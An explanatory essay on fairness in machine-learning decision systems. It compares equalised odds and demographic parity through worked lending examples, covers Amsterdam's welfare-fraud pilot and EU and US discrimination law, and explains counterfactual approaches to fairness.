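Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) divides fairness metrics into two kinds. A metric is bias-preserving if a classifier that predicts every historical label correctly always satisfies it, and bias-transforming if such a classifier may fail it.

Equalised odds is bias-preserving. If Y is the historical label, Ŷ the model's decision and G the person's group, it requires

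P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

Equalized odds requires a lender to approve the same share of each group's good borrowers (the true positive rate) and the same share of each group's bad ones (the false positive rate). Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. A perfect classifier has rates of 100% and 0% in every group, so it satisfies both metrics whatever the labels are.

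Demographic parity is bias-transforming. It requires equal approval rates,

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B),

and the labels do not appear in it. A perfect classifier satisfies it only if both groups have the same share of positive labels.

Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review and counted 13 as bias-preserving. Two of the 13 qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without the protected attribute, such as race or sex. The seven metrics that are not bias-preserving include demographic parity and several that rely on a model of cause and effect, such as counterfactual fairness.

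### The same 90 loans under two rules

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the historical labels mark 60 of A and 30 of B as good borrowers. A perfect classifier approves those 90 people. It satisfies equalised odds, but the approval rates still differ by 30 percentage points. If the lender wants equal approval rates with the same number of loans, it has to approve 45 people from each group. Even if it chooses as well as the labels allow, it turns down 15 good borrowers from A and approves 15 bad ones from B.

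| | Copying the labels | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from A | 60 | 45 |
| Approved from B | 30 | 45 |
| Good borrowers approved, A | 100% | 75% |
| Good borrowers approved, B | 100% | 100% |
| Bad borrowers approved, A | 0% | 0% |
| Bad borrowers approved, B | 0% | 21% |
| Errors against the labels | 0 | 30 |

Now suppose that 15 of B's negative labels are wrong, perhaps because prejudiced loan officers assigned them, and that parity leads the lender to approve exactly those 15 people. The lender then turns away 15 good borrowers under either rule, from B if it copies the labels and from A if it enforces parity, so counting errors doesn't show which rule is better.

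The assumption that parity would select the right 15 people is optimistic, because a model trained on the labels may have no way to tell which of B's 70 negatives are mislabelled. If the lender picked 15 of them at random, it would find only about three of the mislabelled people and make about 39 errors in total. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, makes a similar objection in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026). She says there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, many of which may have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equal numbers.

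Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian describe two worldviews behind the choice of fairness metric in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016). Someone who believes that "what you see is what you get" thinks the records accurately measure the qualities that matter for the decision, and will prefer a metric that relies on the labels. Someone who believes that "we're all equal" thinks the groups do not differ in those qualities and that any gap in the records comes from how society produced them, and will prefer parity. The records cannot be used to settle which view is right, because the disagreement is about how they relate to the qualities themselves, which they do not contain.

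The example with 15 wrong labels fits neither view exactly, since 60 people in A and 45 in B are good borrowers. A lender that could correct the labels and make 105 loans would approve all of these borrowers, which satisfies equalised odds but not parity. Correcting the labels is therefore better than either rule when someone can find the mistakes.

The labels may also be accurate but reflect historical bias, for example because past discrimination has lowered incomes in group B. Wachter and colleagues argue that the status quo is not a neutral starting point, and that a developer who adopts equalised odds accepts it without having to justify that choice. They prefer metrics that force an explicit choice, but acknowledge that blindly enforcing parity could give people loans they cannot repay and so cause more bankruptcies in the group it was meant to help.

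Demographic parity is easier to check than equalised odds because it requires only a list of decisions and each person's group. Checking equalised odds in a lending model already in use requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which lenders rarely find out. A model can also satisfy equalised odds even if its target was badly chosen, such as medical costs in place of health needs.

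### Why common metrics conflict

A lender might want equalised odds and also want an approval to mean the same thing in both groups, so that equal shares of approved borrowers repay. If a share p of a group are good borrowers, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, the share of approved borrowers who repay is

p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR].

Even when the groups have equal TPR and FPR, this share depends on p. Suppose the lender approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in each group. In group A, it approves 48 good borrowers and 8 bad ones, so 86% of them repay. In group B, it approves 24 good borrowers and 14 bad ones, so only 63% repay. The lender could equalise these shares only by making the error rates unequal. Approval rates also differ, at 56% and 38%, so the rule fails demographic parity too.

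Wachter and colleagues point out that perfect prediction removes the conflict between equal error rates and equal repayment rates, because no one who would default is approved in either group. It does not equalize approval rates between the groups. Real models make errors, so whenever base rates differ, a developer has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

### How developers impose a constraint

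One method changes the data before training. A common scheme gives each record from group g with label y the weight

w(g, y) = P(g)P(y) / P(g, y),

which makes group and label unrelated in the weighted data. In the lending example, positive records get a weight of 0.75 in A and 1.5 in B, and negative records get about 1.38 in A and 0.79 in B. Each group then has a weighted total of 45 positives and 55 negatives. Any training method that accepts weights can use these data, but the trained model's approval rates may still differ, particularly on new applicants.

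Constrained optimisation adds the condition to the usual search for the lowest average training loss, L̂(h):

minimise L̂(h)
subject to |P(h(X) = 1 | A) − P(h(X) = 1 | B)| ≤ ε.

Setting ε to 0 requires exact parity, while 0.1 allows a gap of 10 percentage points. Instead of setting a limit, developers can add a penalty for the gap to the loss. Suppose the lender still makes 90 loans and minimises the number of errors plus 0.05 times the square of the gap, measured in percentage points. Its best choice is then to approve 50 applicants from A and 40 from B, which gives 20 errors and a gap of 10 points. A larger penalty would narrow the gap.

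Group thresholds change the decision rule without changing the trained model. The lender might require a 60% chance of repayment from applicants in A and 45% from those in B, choosing the two numbers so that approval rates match. This takes little computation and is easy to adjust, but the lender must know each applicant's group and treat people with the same predicted chance differently because of their group.

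### The case for accuracy and a separate choice of threshold

Some researchers think that fairness constraints should not affect predictions. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), studied decisions about which defendants to detain before trial. They show that the rule that best balances public safety against the harm of detention applies the same risk threshold to everyone, whereas constraints such as parity generally require a different threshold for each race. In a 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating risk as accurately as possible, then choosing thresholds by weighing the harms and benefits of each decision. A court that wants to jail fewer people can then raise the threshold openly, without distorting the estimates.

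Accurate estimates may require information that many people would expect a fair model to ignore. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) cites their paper as evidence that forbidding a model to use the protected attribute can harm people.

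They also object that error rates are a poor guide to how a decision-maker treats a group. Suppose a lender has accurate probabilities and approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In group A, 60 people have a 90% chance and 40 have a 15% chance. In group B, 30 people have a 60% chance and 70 have about a 17% chance. The lender approves 90% of the people in A who would repay but only 60% of those in B, although it applies the same cutoff to everyone. To reach 90% in B, it would have to make more than 50 extra loans to people with about a 17% chance of repaying, and over 40 of them would default.

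This argument is strong when the probabilities are accurate and predict the right outcome, but much weaker when the labels are wrong. In the example with 15 mislabelled people, a model that predicted the labels accurately would underestimate group B's chances, and using a single threshold would carry that error into decisions about applicants.

### When more loans leave a group worse off

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study how fairness constraints affect people after a lending decision. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default. The researchers assume that the bank refuses some applicants whose scores a loan would raise on average, because it loses more from a default than it earns from a repaid loan.

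Suppose the bank earns 1 unit when a customer repays and loses 4 when one defaults. On average, it profits only from applicants with more than an 80% chance of repaying. A borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default, so a loan raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above 67%. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to the applicants most likely to repay.

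| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's scores |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's choice without a constraint) | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.75 |
| 70% | +0.75 |
| 75% | −2.25 |

If parity raises the group's lending rate to 50%, the group gains. At 70%, its scores still rise slightly, but by less than with no constraint, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 75%, its scores fall, which they call active harm, and the constraint would widen the gap in recorded scores that it was meant to close.

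Liu and colleagues prove that parity can cause active harm when the disadvantaged group is small and lending to it at the other group's usual rate would lower its average score. The bank then loses less by raising the small group's lending rate than by cutting the larger group's. Equal opportunity avoids harm in some cases where parity causes it, but it can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank already approves a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's. Neither criterion is better in every setting. Penalising the gap between groups instead of forbidding it leads to the same kinds of outcome.

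The model covers one round of lending and assumes that, on average, a refusal doesn't change a person's score. It also implies that a bank without constraints never lowers a group's average score, which may not hold for a lender that profits from late fees. If errors in the data make the bank systematically underestimate a group's scores, it lends too little to that group, so a constraint has more room to help.

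Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximising the average improvement in the disadvantaged group's scores, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, a bank willing to accept the loss would lend to 50% of the group. The method needs a good model of how loans affect scores, which a bank may not have. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a training method that constrains a measure of how decisions later affected people.

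### Levelling down

A developer can also close a gap by making the better-served group worse off. Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Lowering the first group's rate to 70% would satisfy equal opportunity, but the model would miss more cancers and nobody would benefit. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They argue that common methods encourage it because they measure only the difference between groups and try to preserve overall accuracy.

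They recommend minimum rate constraints instead, such as detecting at least 85% of cancers in every group. The developer could meet this minimum by lowering the threshold for the worse-served group, which would cause more false alarms, and leaving the other group at 90%. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets developers set such minimums. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down.

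A better-off group's loss isn't levelling down when another group's gain requires it. For example, when the lender has only 90 loans to give, the 15 that A loses go to B. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that aren't needed for anyone else's gain, and *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates these from the losses that limited resources make unavoidable.

This risk has appeared in a deployed system. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed its ad delivery to reduce differences between the groups that see its ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the change with real ads. The change reduced these differences, as the settlement's metrics required, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities, an outcome the settlement did not prohibit.

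### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, to choose which benefit applications investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations find no wrongdoing. The city published its plans, consulted experts and welfare recipients, and gave journalists access to the model. The main accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

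The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that excluded nationality, sex and age. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained these figures for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
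| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by most of these measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others were labelled as meriting investigation, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable. The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

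In a trial that used applications from 2021 and 2022 and had no consequences for applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals. The city then reweighted the training data. Among applicants who merited investigation, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse among the rest. This made the two groups almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

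From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on live applications, nearly 1,600 according to the Pulitzer Center article. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also increased the number of investigations, and was about as good as caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

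The excess of flags probably arose because more than half of the training cases were labelled as meriting investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. This is the same change in base rate as in the flu example, and Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could have corrected the excess. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Fixed weights correct the gap in one set of records and can overshoot if the next applicants differ. Chance may also have contributed, since 1,600 applications leave few wrong flags in each group.

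The city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, so the pilot's failure does not show that the caseworkers were fairer. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending the pilot meant returning to the caseworkers' process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing.

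Critics objected to the system's purpose as well as its results. A council that represents welfare recipients called the system disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that equal rates for migrants overall could conceal unfairness to migrant women. He later suggested that the city instead look for people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied, which no constraint on a fraud model would have led it to do.

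### Discrimination law in Europe and the United States

In EU law, a rule that looks neutral can still be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The institution using the rule must then show that it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Wachter and colleagues observe that some courts measure the disadvantage much as demographic parity does, though they do not require exact equality. They argue that a developer who relies on a bias-preserving metric where inequality is already established may give claimants their initial evidence. EU law also permits positive action, within limits, even when a historically favoured group does less well as a result. This is a scholarly reading of the law's aims as of 2021, and it does not make any metric compulsory.

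Satisfying a fairness metric is not a defence by itself. Weerts concludes that fairness methods can measure a difference between men and women but cannot determine whether it is justified. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to detect and reduce bias in their data, but the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 or later.

American law has a similar concept, disparate impact. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, workers can challenge an employment practice that disproportionately excludes a group. The employer must then show a business need, and the workers can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these provisions, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that they cover AI hiring tools.

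The federal government has largely turned against this approach. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. The office wants liability only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Its opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, and the statute remains in force. The EEOC has already withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action (Law360, *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*) and has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the disparate-impact guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

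Other agencies have followed. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a rule that prohibits only intentional discrimination would probably not cover it.

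The Federal Trade Commission argues that disparate-impact cases effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. That objection applies most directly to group thresholds, which use race in each decision, and may extend to reweighting by race. A safer option for an American employer is to look for equally effective models and choose the one that excludes the fewest people from the disadvantaged group. Even under the Justice Department's narrower reading of the law, workers can still point to such an alternative.

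## Training on counterfactuals

A counterfactual is what would have happened had something been different. Researchers use the word for two separate proposals to make models depend less on the past. With decision counterfactuals, a model predicts what would happen to a person under each option an institution has, such as offering them training or not. With group counterfactuals, a model must make the same prediction for a person as it would if they were of another race or sex.

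### Jobseekers and pneumonia patients

*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) describes two cases in which an accurate forecast misleads the people who act on it. In one, an employment service predicts which newly unemployed people will stay out of work for a long time. Suppose that 60% of people in a certain group stay unemployed without training and 45% with it, but the service has trained only 5% of them. The group's long-term unemployment rate in the records is then 0.05 × 45% + 0.95 × 60%, or about 59%, so the model rates its members as high-risk. If officials conclude that training won't help them and give the training places to others, 60% will stay unemployed. The forecast will look correct, but it is one of the harmful self-fulfilling predictions described earlier.

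In the other case, a hospital predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die, so that doctors can decide whom to admit. In data from Pittsburgh, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Suppose 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 20% die if treated at home, and the hospital has given 90% of them intensive care and treated the rest at home. Their recorded death rate is 6.5%. If other patients die at a rate of 10%, the model ranks patients with asthma as safer. If the hospital then sent all patients with asthma home as "low-risk", their death rate would rise to 20%.

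Both forecasts describe what happens if the institution carries on as before. Statisticians separate the possibilities with potential outcomes. Y¹ is the outcome a person would have with the treatment and Y⁰ the outcome without it. If D is 1 for people who got the treatment and 0 for the rest, the recorded outcome is

Y = D × Y¹ + (1 − D) × Y⁰.

An ordinary model learns the average of this mixture, so its predictions build in past decisions as if they were facts about the person. A model of decision counterfactuals predicts E[Y⁰|X] and E[Y¹|X] separately. Its predictions would be 60% and 45% for the jobseekers, and 20% and 5% for the patients with asthma. The counterfactual oracle discussed earlier similarly predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

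### Estimating an outcome that nobody saw

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person, so the missing one has to come from other people. This requires three assumptions.

Among people with the same recorded features, the decision must be unrelated to how they would have fared under each option. If caseworkers chose the most motivated jobseekers for a course and did not record motivation, the course will look more effective than it is. Every kind of person must also have had some chance of each option, a condition called overlap. If the hospital had admitted every patient with asthma, its records would contain no evidence of how these patients fare at home. Finally, one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome, which is called interference. A course that helps its graduates take jobs from other applicants breaks this assumption, because its benefit shrinks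 as more people enrol.

Under these assumptions, the average outcome among similar people who got an option estimates the outcome others like them would have had with it. The doubly robust estimator is a common way to calculate this, and for option d it works as follows.

1. Fit a model μ(d, X) that predicts the outcome of people with features X who got option d.
2. Fit a second model e(d, X) for the probability that people with features X got option d.
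3. Start with the first model's prediction for each person. If the person really got option d, add the prediction error, Y − μ(d, X), divided by e(d, X).
4. Average the corrected values, or train a final model to predict them from X.

Suppose that 20 of 100 similar jobseekers took a course and 8 of the 20 stayed unemployed, a rate of 40%. The outcome model wrongly predicts 50%. Its errors for the 20 add up to 8 − 10 = −2, and dividing by the probability of taking the course, 0.2, gives −10. Averaged over all 100 people, this lowers the estimate by 10 percentage points, to 40%. If the outcome model had correctly predicted 40%, its errors would have added up to zero, and a mistake in the probability would not have changed the estimate. The estimate is therefore right if either the outcome model or the probability model is right. But neither model can correct for an unrecorded reason for the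 decision.

A randomised trial makes the cases comparable by design, but the analysis still needs care. Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* that several trials of job-training programmes did not control for the week people entered. If both the chance of selection and the state of the job market vary from week to week, a simple comparison mixes the effect of the programme with the effect of the job market.

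### Who gets training in Switzerland

In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) applied the method to Swiss records of people who registered as unemployed in 2003. They defined long-term unemployment as 12 months without work after starting a programme, or after an estimated start date for people who had no programme. In their test sample of 32,148 people, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men were long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

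Compared with no programme, computer courses lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by an average of 11.4 points, vocational training by 11.1, language courses by 5.3 and personality training by 1.8. Job-search programmes raised it by 3.4 points and employment programmes by 1.8. The service had used job-search programmes, the least effective option, the most, sending 5,868 people to them and 869 to computer courses or vocational training. Non-citizens, who had a much higher rate of long-term unemployment than citizens, made up 36% of the sample but 20% of the people on computer courses.

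The researchers then simulated two ways of using risk scores. The employment service in Flanders, Belgium, contacts the people at highest risk first. Austria's employment service planned to concentrate support on people in the middle, on the grounds that training would make little difference to those with very good or very bad prospects. The Austrian model also lowered the predicted chances of women with care obligations, but not of men with them. In every row of the table except the last, each person in turn gets the most effective programme that still has room.

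| Who comes first | Long-term unemployed | Gender gap (points) | Long-term unemployed, five times the places | Gender gap (points), five times the places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual allocation | 41.4% | 3.9 | – | – |
| Highest risk | 38.6% | 3.2 | 34.6% | 0.9 |
| Middle risk | 38.6% | 3.4 | 34.6% | 1.2 |
| Highest risk, scores constrained to demographic parity | 38.6% | 3.9 | 34.5% | 2.6 |
| Highest risk, scores constrained to equal opportunity | 38.6% | 4.1 | 34.5% | 3.0 |
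| Highest risk, programme chosen at random | 40.0% | 3.6 | 38.3% | 2.2 |

The gender gap stayed wider with the fairness constraints than without them. Women had higher predicted risks, so the unconstrained scores put more of them near the front of the queue. The constraints made women's scores more like men's, so fewer women got places in the best programmes. Overall unemployment in Zezulka and Genin's results is almost identical with and without the constraints, although they write that the constraints undermine efforts to reduce it.

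In their later paper, Zezulka and Genin say that training tended to help higher-risk workers more, and that the service had been less likely to send these workers to the best programmes. The simulation results are not broken down by risk level, but putting the highest-risk people first led to almost the same overall rate as putting the middle group first. With programmes chosen at random, the rates were 40.0% and 40.2%. These results do not support the Austrian argument that helping people with poor prospects wastes money, but they do not show a large advantage to helping them either.

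The estimates assume that the caseworkers had no important information missing from the data. This is more plausible than usual because the records include the caseworkers' own assessments of their clients. The figures for five times as many places are the least secure, because they assume that a computer course would help each person just as much when five times as many graduates are looking for work. The simulation also ignores errors in the estimated effects, so it probably overstates the gain from matching people to programmes.

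### Risk scores for child-welfare calls

Sometimes a model needs to predict only one potential outcome. Staff at a child-welfare hotline, for example, decide which calls to investigate, and a useful prediction tells them what will happen if they don't investigate. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 30,000 calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The target was whether someone reported the family again within six months.

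An ordinary model trained on all the calls underestimates the risk for families whom an investigation helped, because their records show a good outcome. The counterfactual model was trained only on calls that staff had not investigated, and then scored every call. When Coston and colleagues compared both models with the recorded outcomes, the ordinary model looked better, because those outcomes included the effect of the investigations. When they used the doubly robust method to estimate what would have happened without an investigation, the counterfactual model was better. A back-test on the recorded outcomes would therefore have led the county to choose the wrong model.

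As a check, they looked at children whom social workers later removed from home. If staff had investigated the highest-scoring half of calls, they would have covered 73% of these cases using the counterfactual model and slightly more than half using the ordinary one. The AUC for predicting removal was 0.62 for the counterfactual model and 0.48 for the ordinary one, which is worse than guessing. This check measures agreement with social workers, so it reflects accuracy about harm to children only if social workers judge risk well.

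The same problem affects measures of fairness. In an example from Coston and colleagues, a model perfectly predicts which students will fail an exam without a tutor. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. In the records, some boys whom the model flagged passed, so the model seems to have a higher false positive rate for boys. A developer who adjusted the model to equalize the rates would make its predictions less accurate. Coston and colleagues prove that equal rates on recorded outcomes generally do not imply equal rates on potential outcomes, and they found that a standard correction can widen the gap in the latter.

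### Targeting by risk or by benefit

Like the hospitals discussed earlier, institutions often assume that the people at highest risk will gain most from help. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) tests this assumption on five randomised trials. The treatments were grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but benefits varied widely among people with the same risk.

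Sharma and Wilder then compared treating the people at highest risk with treating those with the largest estimated benefit. Choosing by benefit worked much better when the estimates were accurate, even if the data were somewhat biased or the policymaker gave extra weight to the worst-off. But they obtained accurate estimates only by letting the model see part of the outcomes in advance, because the features in most of the trials were too limited to predict who would benefit. For many institutions, the obstacle is a shortage of informative records rather than the choice of method.

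Results also differ between programmes. In Rhode Island, Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum found that a re-employment service raised wages for all kinds of participants, with the largest gains going to older and lower-income workers. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (2024), another study of Swiss programmes, found that basic courses reduced earnings by an average of 470 Swiss francs a month over three years. People tend to look for work less while on a course. An employment service that used only risk scores could send its most vulnerable clients to a programme that reduces their earnings.

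### Changing the person's group

Group counterfactuals deal with a different problem. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. If A is the person's group, X the other recorded features and U the background factors that group membership does not cause, the prediction Ŷ must satisfy

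P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other group a′. The subscript A←a′ means that the group has been set to a′ and everything it causes recalculated.

Suppose that worse schools lower the admission-test scores of one group by 10 points, so that

X = 70 − 10A + U,

where A is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. U covers everything else that affects the score, and averages zero in both groups. An applicant from the disadvantaged group scores 65. The calculation takes three steps.

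1. Infer the background factors. Since 65 = 70 − 10 + U, U is 5.
2. Change the group by setting A to 0.
3. Recompute the score, which gives 70 + 5 = 75.

A college that predicts first-year marks as 0.8X would predict 52 for this applicant in the actual world and 60 in the counterfactual one, so its prediction is not counterfactually fair. If it uses 56 + 0.8U instead, it predicts 60 in both worlds. An applicant from the other group who scored 75 also has a U of 5, so the prediction is again 60.

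Removing group membership from the data would not have achieved this and can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that knows only the colour of people's cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who drive no worse than anyone else. The insurer will overcharge members of that group, but if it also knew people's race, it could work out how much of the preference for red has nothing to do with driving.

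Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. One version of the model subtracted the average effects of race and sex from the scores, much as in the example above, and another inferred a hidden factor called "knowledge". The two versions had typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. Part of that loss of accuracy may be harmless, because Kusner and colleagues consider the first-year grades themselves biased.

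### Swapping words in the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation applies a simpler form of the idea to text. The developer copies each training example, swaps the words that mark a group, such as "he" and "she", and trains the model on both versions with the same label. Suppose a company hired 60 of 100 applicants whose CVs refer to a man and 30 of 100 whose CVs refer to a woman. After the swap, each group has 200 CVs and 90 hires, so the pronoun no longer predicts the decision. In unlabelled text, if 90 of 100 sentences about nurses say "she" and 10 say "he", adding the swapped copies makes the split 100 to 100.

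This method needs no equations for how gender affects people's lives, but it skips the third step of the calculation, which changes everything that depends on the group. A swapped CV still shows the same career break, hobbies and women's college unless the developer has listed them as details to swap, so a model can learn to penalise those instead of gender. Careless swaps also produce false sentences, for example about a man's pregnancy.

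Kusner and colleagues interpret experiments that randomise the names on job applications as changing how an employer perceives an applicant's race, which is only one of the ways race affects an applicant's chances. Word swapping is likewise best suited to removing the direct effect of a name or pronoun on a model's output.

### A causal model that nobody can test

The test-score example assumed that the same U would apply in either group. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows how much the counterfactual score depends on this assumption. The applicant scored 65, which is 5 points above the group's average of 60, and the other group's average is 70. If the applicant would be 5 points above average in either group, the counterfactual score is 75. But growing up in the other group might also have changed the person's interests and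 luck. If the scores a person would get in the two groups have a correlation of 0.5 and the same spread, the best estimate is 72.5. If the two scores are unrelated, it is 70.

All three versions fit the same records. No experiment could show which is right, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups. Decision counterfactuals assume that cases are comparable. That assumption is also untestable in historical records, but a randomised trial can ensure that it holds. Kusner and colleagues accept that their causal models are provisional conjectures, and suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once. Silva, a co-author of the original paper, favours reporting a range of possible counterfactuals.

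Some critics doubt that the question makes sense. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. If an applicant were of another race, their parents might have the same income as before or the income typical of that group, and the answer differs between these two worlds. Kusner and colleagues reply that changing someone's race is shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which people can make separately. They add that it is hard to call discrimination real while denying that race can cause anything. This is a good defence of treating race as a cause, but it does not settle which specific changes a college should include.

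### How close it comes to demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are basically equivalent. In the example, U has the same distribution in both groups, so predictions that depend only on U do too. Conversely, they claim that a developer can turn any predictor with demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. In their experiments, two simple methods that adjust scores within each group did better than three methods based on counterfactual fairness.

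Silva agrees that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity under the basic version of the definition, but denies that parity makes a predictor counterfactually fair. A college could judge applicants only by how far each stands above or below the average of their own group. That satisfies parity, but it is counterfactually fair only if each person would have had the same standing in the other group, which nobody can test. Rosenblatt and Witter's proof treats the predictor's output as the background factor, so it shows only that the predictor is fair under some causal model, not necessarily the true one. Silva also objects that one of the three methods in their experiments just left out the protected attributes, an approach the original counterfactual fairness paper had rejected.

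Silva is right about the logic, but a developer who adopts the basic version of counterfactual fairness will still get demographic parity and its drawbacks. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) gives an example in which parity is misleading. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of women than men overall, largely because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. That gap would violate parity even if every department treated men and women alike. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness can allow a group difference that arises through the choice of department while forbidding one that arises through prejudice. These versions have no simple link to parity, but someone has to decide which paths are acceptable.

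### When the same prediction means less help

Whether a group counterfactual helps someone depends on what the prediction is for. The applicant who scored 65 gains if the college treats the score as 75 when it awards places, but the same adjustment takes away extra teaching if the college offers it to everyone below 70. Coston and colleagues make this objection with the example of a girl who is likely to fail because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Treating her as if she had always been male would suggest that she needs no tutor. Women in the Swiss simulation likewise lost training places when demographic parity made their risks look like men's.

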